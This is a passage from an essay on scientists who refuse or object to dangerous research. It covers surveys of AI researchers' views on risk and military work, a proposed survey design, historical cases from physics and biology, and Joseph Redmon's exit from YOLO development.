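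Zhang and colleagues also asked about publication. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should have "a strong norm or policy" of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing work before they publish it, though such a discussion can still end in publication. Eighty-four per cent thought researchers must share a general description of their methods every time, while only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. So in 2019 a researcher could withhold a model without breaking a rule that most of her peers supported, but she could not withhold the idea behind it.

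Industry staff were less hostile to military work in general. In the spring of 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies, and 160 (4 per cent) replied. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38 per cent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

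Aiken and colleagues also gave each respondent one of five descriptions of a defence contract that their employer might bid for. When the project was to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 18 of 21 respondents (86 per cent) were willing to work on it. When it was to build augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat, 8 of 19 (42 per cent) were willing. Both groups were small, so these percentages are imprecise.

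Respondents also chose the drawbacks of defence work that mattered most to them personally. The most common choice was discomfort with how the department might use the work, and bad reactions from peers were among the less common. In Bicchieri's terms, this looks more like personal morality than a norm, although people may not notice how much their peers have shaped their opinions.

### Risk and the pace of progress

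AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest survey, it invited authors from six leading conferences and journals in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited responded, about 10 per cent, and the analysis covered 1,580 of the respondents.

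The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

Respondents disagreed about whether AI development should slow down. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

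Researchers' answers about their worries also depend on how the question is worded. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and worry more about deepfakes without contradicting herself, but she is then less likely to give up her job over extinction.

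Two other surveys asked how fast AI should be developed. In one, reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29 per cent said it should. From 1 to 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Coxon resigned, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40 per cent of them wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

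The difference between the combined 55 per cent and the 34 per cent of December 2024 does not establish that opinion has shifted, because the two surveys used different questions and different samples. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

None of the reported questions from these surveys asks whether respondents would turn down capabilities work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed the survey that would come closest, by asking staff whether they would sign a pledge to stop together.

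Asking researchers about risk or pace is a poor substitute for asking what they would refuse. A person can want the whole world to slow down but see no point in stopping alone. Fortune (2026) reports that the employees' letter of July 2026 likewise called for an international effort. Experts may also think others have the duty to act. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

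Some researchers stay in their jobs because they think the risk from AI is high. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high. He told Palisade Research, a non-profit that interviewed current and former staff of AI companies, that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A survey that counted everyone with his estimate as a potential refuser would misclassify him.

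### Saying and doing

The 31 per cent who said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons were responding to a hypothetical decision by their organisation. When Google staff objected to a military contract in 2018, more than 3,000 signed a petition and, as Aiken and colleagues note, several resigned. The comparison is loose, because that contract was for analysing images, not for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Even so, it suggests that many more people will sign a petition than resign.

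CSET later compared its survey with one that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran in 2021. RAND asked software engineers how comfortable they were with military uses of AI, and 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. CSET treats RAND's question as a measure of attitude and its own, about willingness to work on a hypothetical contract, as a measure of behaviour. But both surveys relied on what people said, and neither recorded what anyone did when offered a real contract.

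Surveys can also understate how many researchers would refuse. Someone who says she would stay may be picturing herself as the only person to object, and might leave if five colleagues left first. Zhang and colleagues did not tell respondents how many others would act, so each had to guess. Two people who needed the same number of colleagues to leave first could therefore give opposite answers if only one of them imagined a walkout.

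### What researchers think their colleagues think

The results above do not include researchers' guesses about their colleagues' answers, so they cannot show whether researchers misjudge one another's views. If 58 per cent strongly oppose work on autonomous weapons but each of them thinks only 10 per cent do, an employer could recruit for that work without hearing much objection.

Only 34 per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey wanted a slower pace, so if they represent the field, there was no hidden majority for slowing down at the end of 2024. Those who wanted a slower pace could still have underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed.

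Views at a single company could be quite different from those across the field. O'Callahan's conversations at Google DeepMind suggested that doubt was common there, and a field-wide survey cannot confirm or refute that.

### People who do not answer

The share of invited researchers who would resign over autonomous weapons could be anywhere from about 5 per cent (0.17 × 31), if none of the people who ignored the email from Zhang and colleagues would resign, to 88 per cent, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone cannot rule them out. Respondents had fewer influential publications than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities, where weapons projects may be less likely than in companies.

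People who care about a subject may be more likely to answer a survey about it. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, argued that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey. Its response rate was 15 per cent. Aiken and colleagues tested for a similar effect by removing references to national defence from some of their invitations, and found no discernible difference in response rates. That is mildly reassuring about their survey, although the people who replied could still have differed from those who did not in unmeasured ways.

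The lists that survey teams draw names from create another bias. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents staff at frontier companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. A list of recent conference authors also omits students who chose another subject and researchers who stopped publishing on principle, although a survey would otherwise be the best way to find these quiet abstainers.

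### A survey that could detect pluralistic ignorance

A better survey would start with staff at a few frontier companies, then add people who recently left and doctoral students who considered joining. An outside organisation would have to run it, since employees may not trust a questionnaire from their managers.

Survey questions should describe specific jobs, because researchers disagree about what counts as capabilities work. Examples might include leading the training of a model more powerful than any before it, or designing a chip that runs existing models more cheaply. For each job, respondents would say whether they think it is acceptable for a colleague to take it. They would then guess how many of 100 colleagues at their company would call it unacceptable, with a small payment for accurate guesses. In a separate question, they would guess how many of those 100 would turn the job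 down, because people can expect colleagues to disapprove of a job but take it anyway.

Comparing the true share of objectors with the average guess would separate situations that look the same from outside. The figures here are illustrative.

| Staff who find the job unacceptable | Average guess | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | Pluralistic ignorance: most object and think they are alone |
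| 60% | 60% | Staff know about the doubt, so pay or fear must be keeping them at work |
| 15% | 15% | Most staff are content and know it |
| 15% | 40% | A few vocal objectors seem more numerous than they are |

Low response rates can make the first pattern appear when it does not exist. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers object, and everyone correctly guesses 20 per cent. If 30 per cent of the objectors answer the survey but only 10 per cent of the others do, 60 of the 140 replies, or 43 per cent, come from objectors. The staff then appear to have underestimated the share of objectors by more than half. Choosing 200 people at random and paying them enough that nearly all reply would be better than emailing 20,000 and hearing from a tenth.

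The survey should also ask respondents whether they have turned down capabilities work in the past two years because of its risks, and whether they told anyone why. This would give a first estimate of how many researchers refuse such work without telling anyone their reasons.

Employees may be afraid to admit a refusal even anonymously. A survey can protect them by asking each person to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that someone has refused. If 60 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads, and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent have refused. This method makes the estimate less precise. With 400 respondents, it could be wrong by about ten percentage points either way.

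Surveys could also measure thresholds by asking respondents whether they would decline a project if none of their team had declined, then if a tenth, a quarter or half had. The answers would give a rough estimate of the distribution of thresholds used in Granovetter's model. Repeating the questions with the promise of a safety job at the same salary would show how much of the reluctance to decline is financial.

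The same organisation would need to question respondents again a year later to learn how closely their actions matched their answers. It could also show the first results to some offices and not others, then compare how often staff objected in meetings or turned projects down. The offices would have to be far enough apart that the results did not spread between them.

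## Refusals in physics and biology and what followed

Physicists and biologists have also refused work they thought dangerous. Most of the well-known cases are old enough that we can compare what the refusers asked of their colleagues with what those colleagues then did.

### Nuclear fission: a plan that failed in 1939 and worked in 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to think about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If an atom struck by one particle released two, each of those could strike another atom, and the energy output would grow enormously. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep such work out of the wrong hands. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction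 was unworkable, which was true at the time, and because he had patented the idea, they suspected that he wanted money.

News of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that a cable might follow if physicists in America agreed on secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea and published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

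Nobody had yet published how many neutrons a uranium nucleus released when it split. Fermi thought that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wishes, and the Columbia physicists asked Physical Review to hold their papers. At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. In early April Joliot answered from Paris that he preferred to "publish now", and the plan collapsed.

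The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter published in a journal. Weart, who had the French team's later recollections, gives a longer list of reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. His group would also lose the credit, and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power, if it kept quiet and others did not. An inaccurate American press release made it look as if the main result was already public. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees supported. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Joliot may have been willing to join a large group of well-known physicists but not realised that one had already formed.

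Two weeks later his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. After reading it, a physicist in Britain and several scientists in Germany alerted their governments, which began to support nuclear research.

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a few colleagues to withhold theirs. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave it up in favour of deuterium, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication of Fermi's figure might conceivably have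 changed the course of the war.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley reported an important step towards making plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government help. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier.

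Breit's plan closely resembled Szilard's, including its protection of priority, so the details of the request cannot explain why Szilard's failed and Breit's worked. By June 1940 France was falling to the German army, and few physicists still thought the danger remote. Breit also needed fewer people to agree, because the war had already silenced the Europeans and no one in Joliot's position could undo the arrangement by publishing first.

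This changed the norm for publishing, but Szilard and his friends carried on with the research, and Szilard asked the American government to support it. Their secrecy slowed Germany's work without discouraging anyone in America from building a bomb.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American-led bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the weapon first. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own attempt, Rotblat asked to leave the laboratory at Los Alamos. He first gave his reasons publicly some forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

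In an extract published as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat describes why he kept his reasons for leaving Los Alamos secret. The intelligence chief there had a thick file claiming that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily disprove the details, and the chief conceded that the file was worthless. The chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat and James Chadwick, whose family he had lived with at Los Alamos, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

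Rotblat's colleagues therefore thought he had gone home for family reasons. Several of them had joined because of Germany, as he had, and he asked some of them why they stayed, both before he left and long after. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. An open resignation might have moved some of this last group, but it would have done little about the curiosity of the rest. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

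The project continued without Rotblat. He turned to medical physics, helped to organise a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries discuss how to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Holdren recounts in *Retrospective* that Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Rotblat had done much of this work before he explained why he had left Los Alamos, so his later influence is poor evidence that his resignation changed anyone's mind.

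### Norbert Wiener's open letter

After the Second World War, a researcher at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a paper on controlled missiles that Wiener had written for the government. Wiener refused and published his answer in The Atlantic as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki a scientist could no longer treat sharing information as innocent. He admitted that he could protest only "pro forma", because the researcher could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. But he also said that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He asked other scientists only to decide for themselves if they received similar requests.

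In January 1947 Wiener also cancelled a talk at a conference on calculating machines because the military was paying for the conference, and his decision made national news. *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* (Strand) describes scientists at General Electric debating the questions he had raised. Many scientists admired him, but some were uneasy about scientists censoring themselves. In *Pure Science*, an article in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable, and all the more remarkable because most scientists seemed content with their new prestige and higher salaries. But Fenwick thought Wiener's position was of limited use. By November 1948 Wiener thought scientists were losing their independence even faster than he had expected.

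Wiener refused military work at a time when the military funded much of American science. Moore (2007), in *Disrupting Science*, reports that American federal funding for scientific research and education grew from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970, and that most federal science funding between 1947 and 1960 came from the Department of Defense. According to Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, military agencies paid directly or indirectly for most jobs in science. Wiener was a famous professor, but a young physicist who did the same might have had to leave physics.

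In 1949 Victor Paschkis, a Quaker engineer at Columbia, founded the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, whose members tried to persuade other scientists to give up research that might contribute to war. The society helped its supporters find other jobs. Albert Einstein joined, but at first he refused to let it publish his letter of support because he expected a hostile public reaction. Haverford College's *Society for Social Responsibility in Science records* put the readership of the society's newsletter at about 500 people worldwide, and the society's officers wrote repeatedly in their letters about the difficulty of attracting and keeping members.

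One objection in those letters is that Western scientists would stop only if Russian scientists did too. Fear would also have held back a society of refusers at the time, however good its arguments were. Edward Corson, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, called on scientists to stop new theoretical work on atomic bombs, and according to Paschkis he lost his passport and his job for it. Moore writes that scientists made up more than half of the people the federal government investigated between 1947 and 1954.

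Moore warns against judging such groups only by whether policy changed, because later activists use earlier failures as models or as examples of what to avoid. By the late 1960s many more scientists were attacking military research. Moore attributes this to the wider protest movements of the time and to scientists' own organising, and does not claim that the early refusers caused it.

### The pledge against "Star Wars" money

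In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a system to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In the spring of 1985, scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text, which the American Physical Society has put online, the signers encouraged others to join. One reason they gave was that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' prestige to the programme just when its supporters were seeking votes in Congress.

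The scientists signed in order to be heard. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a discussion of the ethics of signing, points out that those who only wanted to refuse the funds could have done so silently.

The pledge spread quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) counted more than 40 campuses by October, and at 12 of them a majority of the physics faculty had signed. Physics Today reported 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students by 13 May 1986, with majorities in 59 physics research departments. The signatories included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. John Kogut, one of the organisers, later put the total at nearly 7,000. His overriding reason, he wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*,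 was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection.

Most physicists already doubted that the shield would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, commissioned a poll of 549 members of the American Physical Society, and 67 per cent thought SDI very unlikely to be able to defend the whole population (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). The organisers therefore had less persuading to do than Wiener or Paschkis, and anyone who did not depend on SDI money gave up little by signing. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, said that the vast majority of signatories worked in fields of no use to it. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but even one of the organisers conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

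In early 1986, according to a spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times, researchers sent the SDI office 3,000 unsolicited proposals, and it could afford to fund only a tenth of them. Ninety per cent of these applicants could also have withdrawn before the office had money left over, although it might have run out of good proposals much sooner. The replacement argument is strongest in cases like this, where the number of places is fixed and far more people apply than can be funded.

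The organisers mainly wanted to influence Congress, but their effect there is hard to isolate because legislators were also hearing similar objections from others. On 19 June 1986, for example, scientists and engineers from government and industrial laboratories expressed serious concerns in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*.

The effect on physicists' expectations of each other is easier to see. Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about putting pressure on colleagues. He would have had little reason to write this if signing the boycott had been a purely private decision. A petition in favour of SDI research attracted only about 90 scientists, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*. Refusing may therefore have come close to being a norm in some departments, though a narrow one,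 since signatories could still take other military money. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, similarly argues that its organisers challenged military research at universities while presenting themselves in ways that fitted existing institutions.

The pledge's effect on careers is less clear. A professor quoted in The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985) said it would probably hurt the individual researchers who turned the money down, and an assistant professor of physics said that other research funds were getting tight. Both spoke in the first months of the pledge. The 2,800 students and junior researchers who signed had the most to lose, but showing whether their careers suffered would require comparing their later grants and jobs with those of similar people who did not sign.

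### Recombinant DNA: a pause that biologists kept

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different species and put them into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that the altered bacteria might spread disease if they escaped. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg, who had been planning such experiments, met a small group of colleagues at MIT. They published an open letter in Science on 26 July asking biologists to postpone such experiments until an international meeting could assess the hazards.

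The letter asked scientists to defer only two kinds of genetics experiment, those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories agreed to defer these experiments too, and the pause had a foreseeable end. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

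About 150 scientists, along with lawyers, journalists and officials, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They concluded, over the objections of some prominent participants, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976. Its grant holders had to follow them or risk losing their funding, and other countries adopted similar rules. The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal grants.

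Biologists had kept the pause for months before any agency could punish them for breaking it, so funding cannot explain why the pause held at first, though it may explain why the safety rules lasted. A pause of less than a year is also much easier for an ambitious researcher to accept than a permanent ban, particularly when her rivals are waiting too.

Commercial interest did not prevent the pause. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech was pitching the technology to investors two years later. But the patent would be just as valuable after the pause, and perhaps more valuable once rules had reassured the public. The biologists changed what counted as a responsible way to do these experiments without making the experiments themselves unacceptable, which they had never intended to do.

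### Mirror bacteria: giving up a project before it works

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right glove. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to suggest daring research for the US National Science Foundation to support, and making a mirror bacterium was one of their favourite ideas.

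Less than six years later, on 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, publicly called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report to support the call, as Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and natural predators might be unable to keep their numbers down, so an escaped strain could infect people, animals and plants. Scientists had at first discussed these risks mostly in small private meetings.

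Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it, which made their motives harder to doubt. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group does not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have confirmed they will not fund such work. ECOticias names two of them, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, and adds that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror cells.

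Scientific institutions have mostly held meetings. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted an international conference in June 2025, and another followed in Manchester later that year. The US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Participants at these meetings have continued to debate what to do about earlier-stage research, such as work on mirror molecules that stops well short of a living cell.

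Binding rules are further off. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which it hopes will prepare the way for stronger government action. This has some precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes an earlier voluntary pause by virus researchers, after which the US government adopted policies on risky experiments.

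The restraint has not yet been seriously tested. Nobody knows how to make a mirror bacterium, so the absence of active projects may be due as much to difficulty as to conscience. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also notes that mirror life has no practical benefit at present. The restraint would be tested if someone found a profitable use for mirror life, or if making a mirror bacterium became easy.

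### Which explanations fit

The table treats the two attempts at secrecy about fission separately, because they ended so differently. Its entries are simplified.

| Case | Reason stated? | Specific, limited request? | Few laboratories? | Funders or editors on the refusers' side? | Little commercial gain? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | To colleagues | Yes | Yes | Some editors | No | Nothing lasting |
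| Fission, 1940 | To colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, editors | Mostly, in wartime | Publication stopped; research went on |
| Rotblat, 1944 | Not for 40 years | No request | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing at Los Alamos |
| Wiener, 1947 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Debate, few known imitators |
| SDI, 1985–86 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly; grants at stake | Majorities signed; programme went on |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Yes | Fairly few | Yes, NIH | No | A short pause, then safety rules |
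| Mirror bacteria, 2024–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, several | Yes | No known projects so far |

Stating a reason was not enough to change practice, as Wiener found. But in every case where practice changed, the refusers had explained themselves at least to their colleagues, and it is hard to see how it could have changed otherwise. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos could not have followed his example when he appeared to be leaving out of concern for his wife.

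A specific request seems to help for a similar reason. A biologist in 1974 could tell whether her next experiment was on the list, and so could her colleagues, whereas Wiener's readers had to decide which results might do damage. Szilard's 1939 request and the SDI pledge were also specific, yet the request failed and the programme continued despite the pledge.

When only a few laboratories work on a problem, they can reach an agreement more easily, but one person can also break it more easily. Joliot believed that physicists everywhere were racing to count neutrons, when only his group and the one at Columbia were doing such experiments. If he had known this, he might have worried less that someone else would publish first.

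Control of money or publication is the explanation that best fits the results. Where funders or editors sided with the refusers, practice changed or has at least held so far. Where the funder wanted the work done, as the Pentagon did in the 1950s and 1980s, it continued. The exception is 1939, when editors helped the refusers but they could not make a laboratory abroad comply. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because funders may be agreeing to restrictions that most scientists already accept. Their support would then be a result of the new norm as well as a cause of it.

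Commercial gain is the weakest of the five. Biologists paused their research despite the prospect of a new industry, and no one was at Los Alamos for commercial reasons.

A sixth explanation, which deserves at least as much weight, is who would gain if only one side stopped. An escaped bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as any other, so a biologist who held back gave her rivals no weapon, whereas a physicist who did so might have been helping Hitler or, later, Stalin. This is why members of Paschkis's society kept hearing that the Russians should go first. It also explains how secrecy could succeed in 1940, when keeping quiet helped the physicists' own side.

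Six cases are too few to show which condition mattered most, because there are at least as many possible explanations. Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria each met several of the conditions at once, and both were also in biology, where researchers already expected to follow laboratory safety rules.

### The refusals that nobody recorded

These six cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. People write histories of attempts that succeeded or failed dramatically. Suppose scientists made 100 attempts to stop a line of research and 10 succeeded. If historians recorded 80 per cent of the successes but only 5 per cent of the failures, their books would contain 8 successes and 4 or 5 failures. A reader would conclude that nearly two in three attempts succeed, when only one in ten did.

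Quiet refusals are the most likely to be missing from the record. Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds, but officially he left because of his wife. If he had died before publishing his account in 1985, the count might well have been zero. Others may also have left on moral grounds, given a different reason, and never corrected it.

### What AI shares with these cases

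Frontier AI research resembles fission research in 1939 in that a few organisations do the work, each fears that another will succeed first, and some of those involved think the danger is remote. AI researchers also depend on employers who want the work done, as American physicists did in the 1950s. Those who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone see a closer parallel with mirror bacteria, because the winner of the race would be in danger too. Colleagues who doubt this mainly see a valuable technology that a competitor would like to have to itself.

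Most of the conditions that helped the biologists are absent in AI. Mirror life has no known use, while people already pay for AI models and will pay more for better ones. Berg and his colleagues could name the experiments that worried them, but AI researchers disagree about which projects count as capabilities research. A request more like Berg's would name one practice, such as building models whose reasoning is hard to monitor, and say when the pause would end.

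The biggest difference from AI is who funds the research. NIH funded the laboratories that its guidelines restrained, and it did not compete with them. A frontier AI company funds its own research and profits from the results, so refusers inside it cannot appeal to a neutral funder. Governments or investors could try to fill that role, but they may want the technology as much as the company does. Conference organisers and journal editors could hold back academic AI papers, as Breit's committee did with fission papers, but they cannot restrain a company that can sell a model without publishing how it was made.

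## Refusal and objection in academic AI: papers, peer review and conferences

Academic AI researchers often publish their code with their papers, so others can continue a line of work after its inventor gives it up. This happened with YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels the objects in an image. Joseph Redmon developed it as a graduate student at the University of Washington. Many rival programs worked in two stages, but YOLO used a single neural network for the whole task, which made it fast enough for live video. In February 2020 Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military uses and its effect on privacy. His case is unusually easy to follow because new versions of YOLO are numbered and anyone can see who released them.

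### A quiet exit that became public

Redmon had voiced his doubts well before the announcement. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) presented the third version of the program and ended by asking what people would do with it. They noted that many computer vision researchers worked at Google and Facebook, which would use the technology to harvest personal data, and that the military funded much of the other research. A footnote disclosed that the Office of Naval Research and Google were funding the author. They hoped that most people would do harmless things with computer vision, such as counting zebras, but thought that researchers had a duty to consider the harm their work might do. This was an objection rather than a refusal, since they also put the code online.

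Redmon seems to have stopped soon afterwards. In his 2026 talk *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, he says he left AI research after the third version of YOLO, and his website lists no publications between 2018 and 2026. He may therefore have quietly abstained for up to 22 months before most of his colleagues heard about it.

Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) recounts a Twitter discussion that began after NeurIPS announced that authors would have to describe the broader impact of their work. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested that the new section might make some authors realise that their work was not worth submitting. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, challenged her to name a paper that should be held back for that reason. Redmon responded that he had stopped doing computer vision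 research because, although he had loved the work, the ethical issues "became impossible to ignore".

Grosse replied that predicting the social effects of AI was difficult and that specialists should do it. Redmon called this "a really bad argument". A master's student at Stanford thought Redmon could have used his reputation to raise awareness instead, though Redmon had tried that in the 2018 paper. Others suggested he work only on medical imaging. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* describes a similar mix of sympathy and criticism. None of the people whose replies Synced reports said they would consider stopping too.

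### Who carried on with YOLO

The next version appeared nine weeks later. The dates of the first two releases in this table come from *Responding to the Controversy about YOLOv5* (2020), a blog post by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools. The later dates come from *ODverse33* (2025), a comparison of YOLO versions.

| Version | Released | By | Time since Redmon's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
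| YOLOv4 | 23 April 2020 | Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao | 9 weeks |
| YOLOv5 | 9 June 2020 | Glenn Jocher of the company Ultralytics | 16 weeks |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | Ultralytics | About 3 years |
| YOLOv10 | 2024 | Ao Wang, Hui Chen and colleagues | About 4 years |

*YOLOv4* (2020) reports that the new version was 10 per cent more accurate than Redmon's last one and 12 per cent faster. It was designed so that people could train it on one ordinary graphics card. Synced (2020) wrote that the release came "to the relief of many" in computer vision. Redmon praised the effort Bochkovskiy had put into the underlying software, and when he was asked, in effect, for his blessing, he answered that it "doesn't matter what I think".

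Redmon's successors were already at work when he made his announcement. Bochkovskiy had built the version of YOLO that ran on Windows. Jocher had written his own popular version and had made 2,379 changes to it by June 2020. *What is YOLOv5* (2024) dates the start of his work on the fifth version to 1 April 2020, three weeks before the fourth came out. Nobody had to recruit or train these successors, and they didn't need Redmon's permission, so the replacement argument fits this case about as well as it could fit any.

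If Redmon's refusal slowed YOLO at all, it probably did so before he announced it. Two years passed between the third and fourth versions, and some developers may have spent part of that time waiting for him to release the next one. They would then have learned from his announcement that someone else would have to do it. This is speculative, because Bochkovskiy and his co-authors may have needed two years anyway. But anyone who publicly abandons a project that other people can continue risks prompting them to take it over.

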